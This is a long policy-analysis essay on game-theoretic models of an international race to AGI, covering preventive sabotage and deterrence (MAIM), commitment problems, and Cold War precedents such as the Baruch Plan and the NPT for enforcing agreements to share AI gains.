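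The models also leave out disagreement about the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that both states see the same risks, and Roussel and colleagues assume that both know the cost of losing control. In the RAND example with a transfer of 30, the gain from racing is 6. If one state puts the cost of the danger at 10 and the other at 2, the second state races, and the first then races too. To make restraint stable for both, the transfer would have to exceed 40, close to an equal split of the prize.

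The state that worries less therefore determines how much the two have to share. The more worried state could also offer unequal terms, giving the other 50 if it won and accepting only 31 if it lost. Those terms would persuade the other to hold back and still leave the worried state slightly better off than in a race. But if looking unworried gets a state better terms, each government has a reason to play down the danger in public, and its rival may believe it.

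More competitors would make restraint even harder. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds a critical number of firms above which all of them race, even though each expects to be worse off for reaching AGI. An agreement between Washington and Beijing might reduce the danger each faces from the other's programme, but it would not reduce what a third country, or a company that neither government controlled, could gain from AGI.

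## Would a laggard attack or sabotage the leader instead?

A state that is losing a race can also try to stop it. In Forethought's model, each side holds 10 units today, which scores 1 point. Racing scores 4 points times a state's chance of winning, so a state with less than a 25% chance values the race less than what it already has. With a 10% chance, the race is worth about 2.5 units to the laggard, a quarter of the 10 it would keep under a permanent freeze.

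Political scientists use the term preventive war for an attack on a rival that is growing stronger, made while the attacker still has a chance of success. Suppose a laggard's attack will either stop the race for good or start a war that leaves each side with 1 unit, the same as losing the race. If the laggard has a 10% chance of winning the race, it should attack unless the risk of such a war is above 60%. If war would be worse than losing, and leave each side with only a hundredth of a unit, the limit falls to 20%.

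The motive for an attack depends heavily on what happens to the loser. If the loser kept 5 units instead of 1, only a state with less than about a 9% chance of winning would prefer a freeze. If it kept all 10, no state would, because even a hopeless laggard would lose nothing by letting the race run. (A state that minds being behind might still attack.)

Sabotage might only delay the leader, which could suit the laggard even better than a freeze. If the laggard used the delay to raise its chance of winning from 10% to 30%, the race would be worth about 16 units to it. But the leader could sabotage the laggard's programme in return.

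### The threat as a bargaining chip

A laggard may be able to gain from the threat of attack or sabotage without carrying it out. Each side's prospects if talks fail depend partly on what the other can do to it, a point that *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) traces to work by the mathematician John Nash in 1953. A believable threat to stop the race therefore worsens the leader's prospects without a deal.

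The table gives the leader a 90% chance of winning if the race goes ahead. If sabotage works, both sides stay at 10 units, and if it fails, the race continues at the same odds. There is no risk of war, and the two sides divide the surplus from a deal equally.

| Chance that sabotage works | Leader demands | Laggard demands | Laggard gets in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,981 | 3 | 3,011 |
| 25% | 891 | 4 | 4,556 |
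| 50% | 200 | 5 | 4,903 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 5,000 |

Without the threat of sabotage, the leader would refuse any deal that gave the laggard more than 6,019 units. If sabotage were certain to work, that limit would rise to 9,990. The least the laggard would accept also rises slightly, but the range of possible deals still becomes much wider. A threat with only an even chance of success gets the laggard nearly as much as one that can't fail, because a cautious leader is very reluctant to risk a prize it has almost won.

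The threat matters only if the laggard would carry it out. A laggard with a 26% chance of winning would rather race than stop the race, so the leader could ignore its threats, and the laggard would get about 4,550 units. A laggard with a 24% chance would rather stop the race, and could get 5,000. Nobody could measure the odds that precisely, but the example shows why a laggard might want to look more desperate than it is.

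In this model, a leader could remove the motive for an attack by guaranteeing the loser just 10 units, a thousandth of the total. Even a laggard with no hope of winning would then be no worse off than it is today. But the laggard could still hold out for much more, and the guarantee would work only if the laggard trusted it.

The leader might prefer to protect its project so well that sabotage can't work, which would return the two sides to the first row of the table. However, the laggard would probably notice this work and have to act before the protection was complete or lose the option for good, so the leader's effort to protect its project could provoke the attack.

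### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence first. Katzke and Futerman (2024) reply in *The Manhattan Trap* that the reasons for such a race are also reasons for a rival to attack.

Supporters of racing assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument. China and Russia rely on the threat of nuclear retaliation for their safety. If they believed that American superintelligence would soon disable their nuclear forces, they might judge a limited attack on the project less risky than waiting, since both sides would want to avoid nuclear war. Advocates of American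 dominance add to this fear. Dario Amodei, for example, has written of using AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which the Chinese government could reasonably read as a warning.

A rival that can steal the leader's research can keep pace, and the leader may never get its advantage. If better security prevents the theft, the rival has more reason to attack, and a project concentrated in a few secure sites is an easier target. In one war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, states that were behind in the race regularly turned to direct military conflict. However, players in a war game presumably take the stakes more seriously than a real government might.

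Katzke and Futerman allow three exceptions, and think none of them helps the case for racing.

1. The rival may not have realised what superintelligence would mean. But then it isn't racing, so the leader has no need to beat it.
2. The leader may be able to hide its project. They think this unlikely, because a rival could watch its energy use, buildings, supply chains and researchers.
3. The rival may think it can win. That requires a very close race, in which the leader has no spare time for precautions.

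The first reply works only against a government that races because its rival does. If companies would build superintelligence for profit anyway, a rival could ignore the danger for years and then notice it suddenly. The third exception applies widely in Forethought's model, where a laggard with more than a 25% chance of winning would rather race than stop the race. The trap is therefore most dangerous for a leader that is far ahead, which is the position advocates of racing hope to reach.

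Katzke and Futerman add that the winner might lose control of its superintelligence, or that whoever controls it might seize power at home. They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for the coordination game that appears in several models of shared catastrophe. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table swaps the last two numbers, which would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did.) With the corrected payoffs, a state should hold back if it is more than 11% confident that its rival will too.

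RAND's model, by contrast, was a prisoner's dilemma, because racing alone had a payoff of 63 and mutual restraint only 55. The threat of attack can turn this game into the other. If the state that raced alone faced even a 13% chance of an attack that left it with nothing, its average payoff would fall below 55, and it would do better to hold back too.

The 11% figure rests on illustrative payoffs, and another of Katzke and Futerman's examples is much less encouraging. They imagine that the American government is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. The government also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States stops, which it considers just as bad. If it cares only about national survival, it will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. It would stop only if it were more than 90% confident that China would hold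 back.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of attack could be stabilizing. They expect that rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence. If every state knows this, none should try. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers hold back because the victim of an attack would retaliate. MAIM relies instead on rivals acting before superintelligence exists. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares it to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. The comparison shows that states do act in this way, but Iran, unlike the United States and China, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

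MAIM is partly a prediction that rivals will behave this way whether or not anyone endorses it. The rest is advice on making the result safer through talks about which activities would provoke a response, graduated responses, and ways for each side to see what the other is doing. Critics have raised four main objections.

The first is that nobody knows where the threshold lies. A nuclear strike is an obvious event, but AI improves by degrees. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a leader could expand its computing and training runs a little at a time, so that no single step seemed worth a crisis. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a threshold at fully autonomous AI research, when AIs design their successors without people. They add that a vague threshold can still deter. American generals have said that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear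 weapons, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested them.

That reply shows that a threshold needn't be exact, but governments might still not recognise this one in time. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of AI improving AI may already have begun, given how much AI engineering now relies on coding agents, and it's hard to say when AI goes from helping with the research to doing it. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has argued that the final stage might last only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years, and that states could set an earlier threshold if those projections are wrong.

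A second objection is that the threat of sabotage might not deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that a state that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is wrecked by a rival. In Forethought's numbers, a leader ends up with 10 units in both cases. If sabotage has only an even chance of working, carrying on is worth 200 units to the leader, so it should carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still make a leader avoid the most provocative methods and spend resources on protection, and that a leader that pressed on regardless would reveal its intentions. These effects are real, but they would only slow a determined leader. In the model, the threat deters the leader far more when it comes with an offer to share, because a leader choosing between 200 units and half of the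 total has an excellent reason to stop.

Third, the leader could spread its computing over many sites or move it to protected ones. Hendrycks and Khoja think this would be slow and expensive while frontier AI depends on a few enormous data centres, and would shrink the leader's lead. Delaney likewise thinks a long effort to protect the project might give China time to catch up. In the long run, however, Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to make superintelligence possible on widely accessible hardware. A rival might then be unable to threaten the leader's project because it couldn't find it.

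Escalation is the most serious objection. A state with poor intelligence might attack too early, or attack a project that was no threat to it. Delaney warns that because AI facilities also serve the civilian economy and the armed forces, the victim could see an attack as much more hostile than the attacker intended. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They also think that starting with mild measures would give both sides time to negotiate. Their answer is only partly convincing, because a policy that makes sabotage seem normal could lead a cautious government to launch attacks it would otherwise have ruled out. However, a government that knew what to expect might also avoid provoking an attack.

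RAND researchers have suggested alternatives to threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, advise the United States to improve its ability to withstand an adversary's AI, however the technology develops. Resilience would also reduce the motive for preventive war, because a state that could keep more of what it has after losing the race would have less reason to stop it by force.

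### Would a government really do it?

Delaney breaks MAIM's prediction into three steps, taking the United States as the leader and China as the laggard. For the prediction to hold, China must first expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, which Delaney puts at about 70%. China must then take action that delays American AI by at least six months (60%, if the first step holds), and the United States must back down instead of risking a world war (60%, if the first two hold). Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that the prediction holds. These are one researcher's judgements, but they show that MAIM can fail even if each step is more likely than not. The same figures imply about a 17% chance that China acts and the United States does not back down.

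Rendall and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that states would start a preventive war over AI. First, policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. Second, an attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. Third, it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival to stop an activity that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues don't regard these reasons as conclusive. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a state might take that risk again if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could also turn into war more easily during an AI race.

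The RAND study *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines what might tempt states to fight over the technology, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to a rival. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) place Burdette's work at the low end of views on how likely such a war is, and Hendrycks's at the high end.

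Much of the disagreement is about what leaders will believe. The newsletter Import AI summarises RAND's answer as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI", and sees a dilemma, because warning leaders how much AI could change might make an attack more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja think it is too late to worry about that, because security analysts in both countries already understand the stakes. Ignorance would also be dangerous. A government that thinks superintelligence is science fiction won't attack a rival over it, but it also won't offer to share it or take precautions against losing control of it.

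A third country could upset a bargain between the two leaders. An agreement that divided everything between the United States and China, for example, would not reassure Russia. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to turn to sabotage because it can't otherwise compete. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state in that position might even prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying its rivals' work.

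Patell and Guest propose that the United States reassure its rivals that it would not use AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. They argue that this is in its own interest, because a preventive war would be terrible for the United States even if it won. The reassurance needn't be complete. Suppose a laggard has a 10% chance of winning the race and expects, if it loses, either to keep its 10 units or to fall to 1. It would prefer the race to a freeze if it thought the chance of ruin after defeat was below a third. If an attack carried a 20% risk of an equally ruinous war, the laggard would attack only if it thought the chance of ruin after defeat was above 56%.

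Rivals may also doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, or that the United States is on course to get one. Either doubt reduces the reassurance they need. But if a rival is sure that the United States both will get the advantage and wants to use it, Patell and Guest think their measures would probably not be enough.

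## Why would the winner keep sharing once it had won?

A promise to share the gains takes effect only after one state has won, when nobody can force the winner to keep it. In Forethought's model, two evenly matched states might agree to take 5,000 units each. Once one of them has a decisive strategic advantage, it can take all 10,000, and the other can no longer threaten it. Either state could lose, so before signing, both have to consider that the winner might not share.

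With logarithmic utility, the winner gains little by cheating, since doubling its 5,000 units adds only 0.3 points. It would do better to keep its word if breaking the agreement carried more than a 7.5% risk of falling to 1 unit. Ordinary states face this kind of risk when they break treaties because others can punish them. But as Forethought points out, sanctions and a damaged reputation don't matter to a state that can dominate everyone by breaking its promise, so even a small gain may be enough to tempt it.

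### A promise the rising state can't make

Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather leave the other alone than risk a gunfight. With no sheriff to enforce a promise, neither can trust the other not to shoot him when he turns round. The threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation in repeated dealings, but it doesn't work here because the victim would be dead.

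States have the same difficulty when one of them is gaining power quickly. Powell (2006) gives a general account of it in *War as a Commitment Problem*. To illustrate, suppose two states divide an income of 100 a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of it and leave the rest to the winner. If each has an even chance of winning, fighting is worth 40 a year to each, so both would rather split the income equally.

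Now suppose one state is rising, and from next year will have an 80% chance of winning a war. It could then get 64 a year by fighting (80% of the remaining 80), so it will not accept less. That leaves the declining state with at most 36. Fighting now would give the declining state 40, so it fights. If the rising state's chance rose only to 70%, it could get 56 by fighting, the declining state could keep as much as 44, and they would stay at peace.

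The rising state would willingly promise to keep accepting 50, because a war now is worth only 40 to it too. But both sides know that it will be able to demand 64 next year. It could hand over the entire 100 this year, but that would not make up for the decades in which the other state would get only 36.

Powell's rule is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power in one period is larger than the surplus from a deal. In the example, the surplus is 20 (100 minus 40 for each side). A rise to 80% adds 24 to what the rising state can get by force, which is more than the surplus, while a rise to 70% adds 16, which is less. Powell finds the same pattern in coups and civil wars, where one side uses a wasteful method to lock in a share before it loses the chance. A state that races for AI because it doesn't trust its rival's promises is doing much the same.

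This mistrust can arise even if neither side is wicked and, as Fearon assumes, both know exactly what the other wants. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack. Before 1914, Austrian and German leaders worried about what a more powerful Russia would do in the Balkans. A Russian promise of restraint might have suited everyone, but Fearon thinks it would have been so plainly unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. An agreement to share the gains of AI could fail for the same reason, before anyone tried to negotiate it.

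### Why a decisive advantage is the extreme case

Even a state certain to win a war may have a reason to leave its rival something. In the example, it would get only 80 by fighting, because the war would destroy 20, so it might let the rival keep up to 20 to avoid the war. The rival's bargaining power comes entirely from the losses that conquering it would cause. A state that could disarm its rivals without bloodshed would not have even this reason to share, and it could credibly promise them only what it handed over in advance.

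In Forethought's model, the leader has little to give today because it holds only 10 units. If it gave them all to the laggard, the laggard would have 20 units, which are worth 1.3 points, while racing at even odds is worth 2. A laggard would accept only if it had less than about a 33% chance of winning and expected the winner to let it keep the 20 units afterwards.

The speed of the change matters as well as its size. Powell describes a model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger. If each small concession changes the military balance only slightly, they never fight. One state takes slice after slice, and each demand leaves the other indifferent between giving way and going to war. The bargaining can break down when one slice changes the balance abruptly, perhaps because it contains a mountain pass. Gradual progress in AI might avoid such a breakdown,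 although the laggard would still lose ground a little at a time. An intelligence explosion would be more likely to cause one, because it would change the balance abruptly.

The political scientists Debs and Monteiro offer a partial reply, described in Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*. They argue that a state that could clearly see its rival's military investments could deter them by threatening war, as long as those investments took time to produce results. The dangerous shift in power would then never happen. On this view, the commitment problem leads to war only when states are unsure whether such a shift is coming.

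Their argument gives some support to the idea of deterring an AI project by threatening to sabotage it. But it relies on rivals being able to tell what an investment is for. A large data centre has obvious commercial uses, and its owner can truthfully cite them while also using it to pursue a decisive advantage.

### How likely must the deal be to hold?

Forethought notes that states might accept a deal with some chance of collapse if the terms are attractive enough, and it uses a model to calculate how large that chance could be.

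Suppose a state that signs the deal gives up its own attempt to win. If its rival then betrays it, the state ends up with 1 unit. Let q be the chance that the deal holds.

1. At even odds, racing scores 2 points.
2. An equal split scores log₁₀(5,000), or about 3.70, if the rival keeps the deal.
3. Betrayal scores 0.
4. Signing therefore scores 3.70q on average, which is better than racing if q is above 2 ÷ 3.70, or about 54%.

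A cautious state would accept just 1% of the total if that share were guaranteed, but without a guarantee, it would have to place a lot of trust in the winner to deliver it.

Increasing the total from 10,000 units to 1,000,000 would lower the threshold only to 53%, and no total, however large, would bring it below 50%. This is because a state with logarithmic utility values half of a huge total almost as much as all of it. Its choice therefore depends mostly on how its chance of winning the race compares with the chance that its rival keeps its word. A laggard with a 20% chance of winning needs to be only 22% sure that its rival will keep its word, while a leader with an 80% chance would have to be 87% sure before it gave up racing.

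Less cautious states need more trust to accept an equal split. At even odds of winning, a state with square-root utility must be at least 71% confident that the winner will keep sharing. If its utility is linear, any doubt rules out an equal split.

The threshold also rises if the race is less decisive. Suppose the winner would get 9,000 units and leave the loser 1,000, with or without an agreement. A state would then have to be 68% sure the deal would hold before it gave up racing, because losing would be less bad. A more decisive advantage lowers the trust a state needs, but it also gives the state less reason to trust anyone.

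These figures treat a deal as something a state keeps or breaks once. A permanent agreement would have to survive many changes of government. If the chance of a breach were just 1% a year, the chance that the deal was still in force would fall below 54% after sixty-one years. (A state that enjoyed its share for sixty years would of course have done far better than one betrayed at the start.)

### When signing costs a state nothing

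The 54% figure assumes that a state can no longer win once it signs. If it can return to racing when the deal collapses, it needs less trust, as the following table shows for a state that starts with even odds.

| Chance of winning the race if the deal collapses | Confidence needed to sign |
|---|---|
| None | 54% |
| 20% | 41% |
| 30% | 32% |
| 40% | 19% |
| 50% (unchanged) | Any chance at all |

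In the last row, the state loses nothing by trying the deal. If the deal holds, it gets 5,000 units, and if the deal fails, it is back in the same race as before, provided it discovers the breach in time. If it finds out only when its rival has won, it is in the first row, no matter what it has kept in reserve.

The two states could also keep developing AI at full speed and agree only that the winner will give the loser half the gains. Each would then have an even chance of being the one that has to share. A state that intended to keep its word would sign if it thought there was at least an 8% chance that its rival would too. If the winner owed only a tenth of the gains, a 2% chance would be enough. A state willing to cheat could sign without trusting its rival at all, since it would keep everything if it won and might receive something if it lost.

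So an agreement of this kind is easy to sign, and the other side learns very little from a signature. It would also leave the dangers of the race in place unless both sides trusted that the payment would come enough to slow down. An agreement that restrains the states requires more trust from whichever state would find it harder to start racing again.

Fearon's example of Finland in 1939 shows how a concession can weaken the state that makes it. Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to help defend Leningrad. The islands mattered little, but the Finns thought Stalin would use the stronger position they gave him to press for more. They refused, and the two countries fought a war that both had wanted to avoid. A state that is behind in AI might likewise fear that closing its most advanced laboratories would expose it to further demands.

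### The Baruch Plan and the order of steps

Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States would have given up its atomic monopoly in exchange for international control of atomic energy. But the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on whether American disarmament or international control should come first.

The plan began as a milder proposal. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, asked consultants led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer to design a system of international control. The resulting report of March 1946 left out enforcement to avoid suggesting that the United States mistrusted the Soviet Union. Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, adopted most of the report but insisted on penalties. According to a history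 by OSTI, the US Department of Energy's office for scientific information, he wanted punishment to be "immediate and certain", with no veto in the Security Council.

Under Baruch's terms, the United States would keep its bombs until the whole system of international control and inspection was in place and working. An online essay, *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, describes the offer as intrusive inspections in exchange for "a pinky promise" that the Americans would disarm later.

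Five days after Baruch presented the plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Only the United States had atomic weapons at the time, and the American ambassador in Moscow, Walter Bedell Smith, reported that the Soviet proposal would ban their production and use and destroy the existing ones.

Each proposal put the risk on the other side. If the Soviet Union had opened its territory and stopped work on a bomb, and the Americans had then found a reason to keep theirs, it would have had no good response. If the United States had destroyed its bombs first, a secret Soviet programme might have produced the only bombs in the world. The positions weren't quite symmetrical, since the Americans would still have known how to build a bomb after scrapping theirs. In the table's terms, the United States could have returned to the race with good odds, while the Soviet Union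 would have lost time it badly needed.

The gap narrowed a little over the year. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on documents from Stalin's archive, shows that a Soviet scientific adviser warned in October that the delegation seemed to oppose any verification. In November, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control, with special inspection bodies under the Security Council, which would have left the Soviet veto intact. When the commission voted in December, ten members supported the report containing Baruch's proposals and two, the Soviet Union and Poland, abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. In 1948 the Soviet Union still held that a proposed quota system for atomic production was no use without a ban on the weapons.

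### Was commitment really the obstacle?

The dispute over the order of steps fits the commitment problem well, but the plan had many other troubles. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) study the attempts to control nuclear technology between 1944 and 1951 and conclude that there were more than enough causes for their failure. The two governments expected very different things from an agreement and had conflicting interests around the world. Their mistrust of each other had been growing since early 1945. By mid-1946, when Baruch spoke, the American administration had given up whatever hope it had in international control.

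A simpler explanation is that Stalin wanted a bomb and would have refused any terms. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before the Baruch Plan existed. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb.

But Gromyko added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons," according to the Wilson Center. If that was Stalin's reason for building a bomb, he was partly responding to the commitment problem. If he wanted the bomb for its own sake, a perfectly trustworthy America would not have changed his mind. This one remark can't settle which motive he had, since Gromyko made it decades later and was a diplomat with a reputation to protect.

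The Soviet Union also had a good alternative to signing, because it expected to build its own bomb, and did so in 1949. Stalin only had to get through a few dangerous years, so even a fairly trustworthy American offer might not have been worth the risk. By contrast, a state without an agreement in the race Forethought describes may lose nearly everything.

Zaidi and Dafoe stress that this is a single case, in which one large shock might have changed the outcome, and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. They also note that AI differs from nuclear technology in that private companies are developing it, it already has great commercial value, and its development is probably harder to verify. On the other hand, the Soviet Union and the United States had more sharply opposed economic systems, and knew less about each other, than today's great powers.

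The difference between nuclear weapons and AI that matters most for the winner's promise to keep sharing may be their strategic value. Once a nuclear power can retaliate after any attack, more weapons add little to its position, but AI has no obvious plateau. If the Soviet Union had been betrayed in 1947, it could still have hoped to gain the ability to retaliate later, as it eventually did, whereas a state betrayed in an AI race might never catch up.

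It is mildly encouraging that influential people in a country with a monopoly on the world's most powerful weapon seriously considered giving it up. Zaidi and Dafoe find that radical schemes for control can win broad support, including from people who normally think in terms of power and national interest. But they also find that this support can be cynical and short-lived, so a rival would be unwise to rely on it.

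### Sharing knowledge instead of promising payment

A leading power can sometimes benefit from giving away part of its new strength. Fearon notes that a rising state might do this to avoid an attack, provided it can reliably transfer the sources of power. In the old European balance of power, a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals gain some too, which gave them less reason to fight a preventive war.

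Stafford and Trager apply a related idea to technology in *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. They model two competitors developing a technology that benefits whoever deploys it but endangers everyone. The laggard agrees not to pursue that technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries.

Sharing discoveries as they are made is more believable than promising a large payment after winning. If the laggard gives up the race in exchange for a promised payment, it can do nothing by the time it learns that no payment is coming. If the leader instead shares discoveries as it makes them, the laggard receives part of the bargain every year. Should the sharing stop, the laggard can resume racing, using everything it has learned so far. The leader keeps sharing because it doesn't want the race to start again, so the arrangement can work without a court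 or much goodwill.

Stafford and Trager add that neither side needs perfect monitoring. But when the rewards for being ahead are high, the rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

The leader has the most reason to keep sharing when the laggard is close enough to cause trouble but far enough behind to prefer a steady supply of technology to racing. If the laggard is hopelessly behind, it cannot make a useful threat, so the leader loses little by ignoring it. A laggard that is nearly level has a good chance of winning and would want a great deal in return for giving that up. The leader might also worry that sharing would put its rival in front.

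This is in tension with Forethought's result, because the states with the most to gain from a guaranteed division are evenly matched, and may be too evenly matched for a bargain over knowledge to work. They would then need another way to make a promise binding.

Under an AI agreement of this kind, the leader might share advances in medicine, energy or materials while the laggard stayed out of the race to superintelligence. The laggard would have to keep enough researchers and computing power to make its threat to join the race credible, which the leader might find alarming. If the laggard let its AI industry decay, it would lose its leverage over the leader even if neither side had broken a promise.

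### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests

The main historical case for this kind of bargain is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. Most of its members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In exchange, they get help with peaceful nuclear technology, such as power stations and medical isotopes. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that they aren't diverting material to bombs. A member can withdraw with three months' notice, so it keeps some ability to resume the race.

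In the same treaty, the five recognised nuclear powers also undertook to negotiate towards disarmament, which is closer to a promise to share after victory. They have cut their combined stockpiles a great deal since the Cold War, but more than half a century after the treaty, none of them has given up its weapons. They have better kept the promise to share civilian technology, which members have received fairly steadily, a little at a time.

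It is only rough evidence. A nuclear-armed state would give up far more by disarming than by helping with a reactor, so we would expect the promise of help to be easier to keep in any case. Many members probably didn't much want a bomb, or had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. The treaty also didn't restrain everyone. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

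Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, concedes in The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction* that the non-proliferation system has failed to stop several countries from getting the bomb. He still calls it "one of the last points of stability that we have", and expects a good number of countries to follow if more pursue nuclear weapons. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes a continuing debate over whether the system has done more harm than good, in which critics object to trading peaceful technology for restraint. Civilian nuclear skills are also useful for making weapons. In Stafford and Trager's argument, this overlap is useful because it keeps the laggard's threat alive, but it also makes the threat easier to carry out. The problem would be worse with AI if systems built for medicine or engineering could also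 speed up AI research.

The timing of the treaty may matter more than its terms. A former scientific adviser to the French delegation at the 1940s negotiations recalled in the IAEA Bulletin (1986) that the Soviet Union had proposed a very similar one in 1947. The other side rejected it while the United States still had its nuclear monopoly. By 1968 both superpowers had arsenals that the other could not destroy in a first strike, and the treaty was unlikely to give either a decisive advantage or take one away. Their main shared concern was to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

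Unlike either superpower in 1968, an AI leader on the way to a decisive strategic advantage could get so close to finishing that the laggard could no longer catch up. Before then, the leader might share discoveries faithfully for years because it feared a renewed race. After that point, the laggard's threat to resume racing would no longer work, and the leader could stop sharing. A laggard that expected this would want to resume the race before that point, and the leader would have to persuade it that the point was still a long way off.

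## What could hold both sides to the agreement?

Nobody can make a state share the gains it promised once it dominates the world. Enforcement proposals therefore try to prevent either state from becoming dominant, or to have the promised share delivered by something that neither state controls.

### Growing in step

Forethought suggests that the two states could agree to grow together, keeping roughly the balance of power they started with. If one grew too fast or grabbed something early, the other would retaliate. In Forethought's model, each side would grow from 10 units to 5,000 in about nine doublings. As they grew, each would make a series of small promises while the other could still hurt it, instead of one enormous promise to be kept after one side had won.

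The agreement works only if each side can observe the other's resources and capabilities, no single breach can be decisive, and both governments care enough about future cooperation to pass up a quick gain.

Cold War arms control met the first condition with satellites and, later, inspectors. Under the SALT agreements of the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union counted each other's missile launchers from space. START, which they signed in 1991, added inspections on the ground. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 dealt with the second condition by limiting defences, which looks odd at first. But a country that could shoot down incoming missiles might risk a first strike, so both agreed to stay vulnerable. Forethought infers that two AI powers might each want to leave the other a way of disabling its systems. (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is one version of this idea.)

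None of these treaties is still in force. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and New START, the last successor to START, expired in 2026, three years after Russia suspended it. But they lasted for decades between governments that deeply distrusted each other.

The table shows how likely inspectors must be to catch a cheater for a state to prefer keeping its 5,000 units to cheating. It assumes that a cheater either takes all 10,000 units or is caught in time. In the middle column, discovery puts both sides back in a race with even odds, and in the last column, it ruins the cheater.

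| How utility rises with resources | Discovery restarts the race | Discovery leaves the cheater with 1 unit |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 15% | 7.5% |
| Square root | 59% | 30% |
| Linear | No chance is high enough | 50% |

Inspectors who would catch a cheat one time in six could therefore restrain two very cautious states. A state with linear utility values an even race as highly as the deal, so returning to the race would not punish it. It would be deterred only by a penalty that left it worse off than that race.

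Inspectors need to detect a violation in time for the other side to respond. In the Cold War, a country would have needed years to build enough missiles to disarm its rival. Forethought worries that the technologies that let one side break away might be easy to accumulate in secret. If a state can go from parity to dominance between two inspections, even thorough inspections offer little protection.

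### Agreements with an end date

A state that isn't sure what it is signing away could sign for a limited period. In Forethought's example, the first agreement covers only resources likely to be useful within twenty years, and the two sides commit to negotiating about the rest near the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed its members to call a review after thirty years, partly because they didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would turn out to be. Forethought thinks this clause may have made the treaty possible. No member has ever called the review, and in 1991, when they first could have, they agreed to ban mining instead. Antarctica is an imperfect precedent for advanced AI, though, because no member could have used the continent to dominate the others.

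When an AI agreement came up for renewal, the stronger side would get better terms, and both sides would know this from the start. The temptation to pull ahead before then depends on how large a lead a state could get. With logarithmic utility, a shift from even odds to 70–30 by the renewal date would barely improve a state's terms, but a shift to 90–10 would raise its share by about two-fifths. A modest head start would do little harm in ordinary times, but during an intelligence explosion it could grow into a huge one before the talks were over.

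A fixed date has another flaw. As in RAND's model of repeated choices, two states that know which round is the last have a reason to race from the first. A rolling term might avoid this. The agreement could always have twenty years left to run unless one side gave notice, and the notice would warn the other. (Twenty years' notice is itself only a promise, of course.)

### Handing enforcement to machines

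AI might let states make credible promises that they can't make today. A government could authorize an AI system to punish a breach even when human leaders would see no point in doing so. The Soviet Union built a crude machine of this kind, Dead Hand, to launch its missiles after an attack that killed its leaders. Forethought imagines a subtler system that would meet a small breach with a small response. A state could also bind itself by installing an AI system able to damage the state's own economy or forces if the state broke the agreement.

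The last column of the table suggests that such a device needn't be very reliable to deter a cautious winner.

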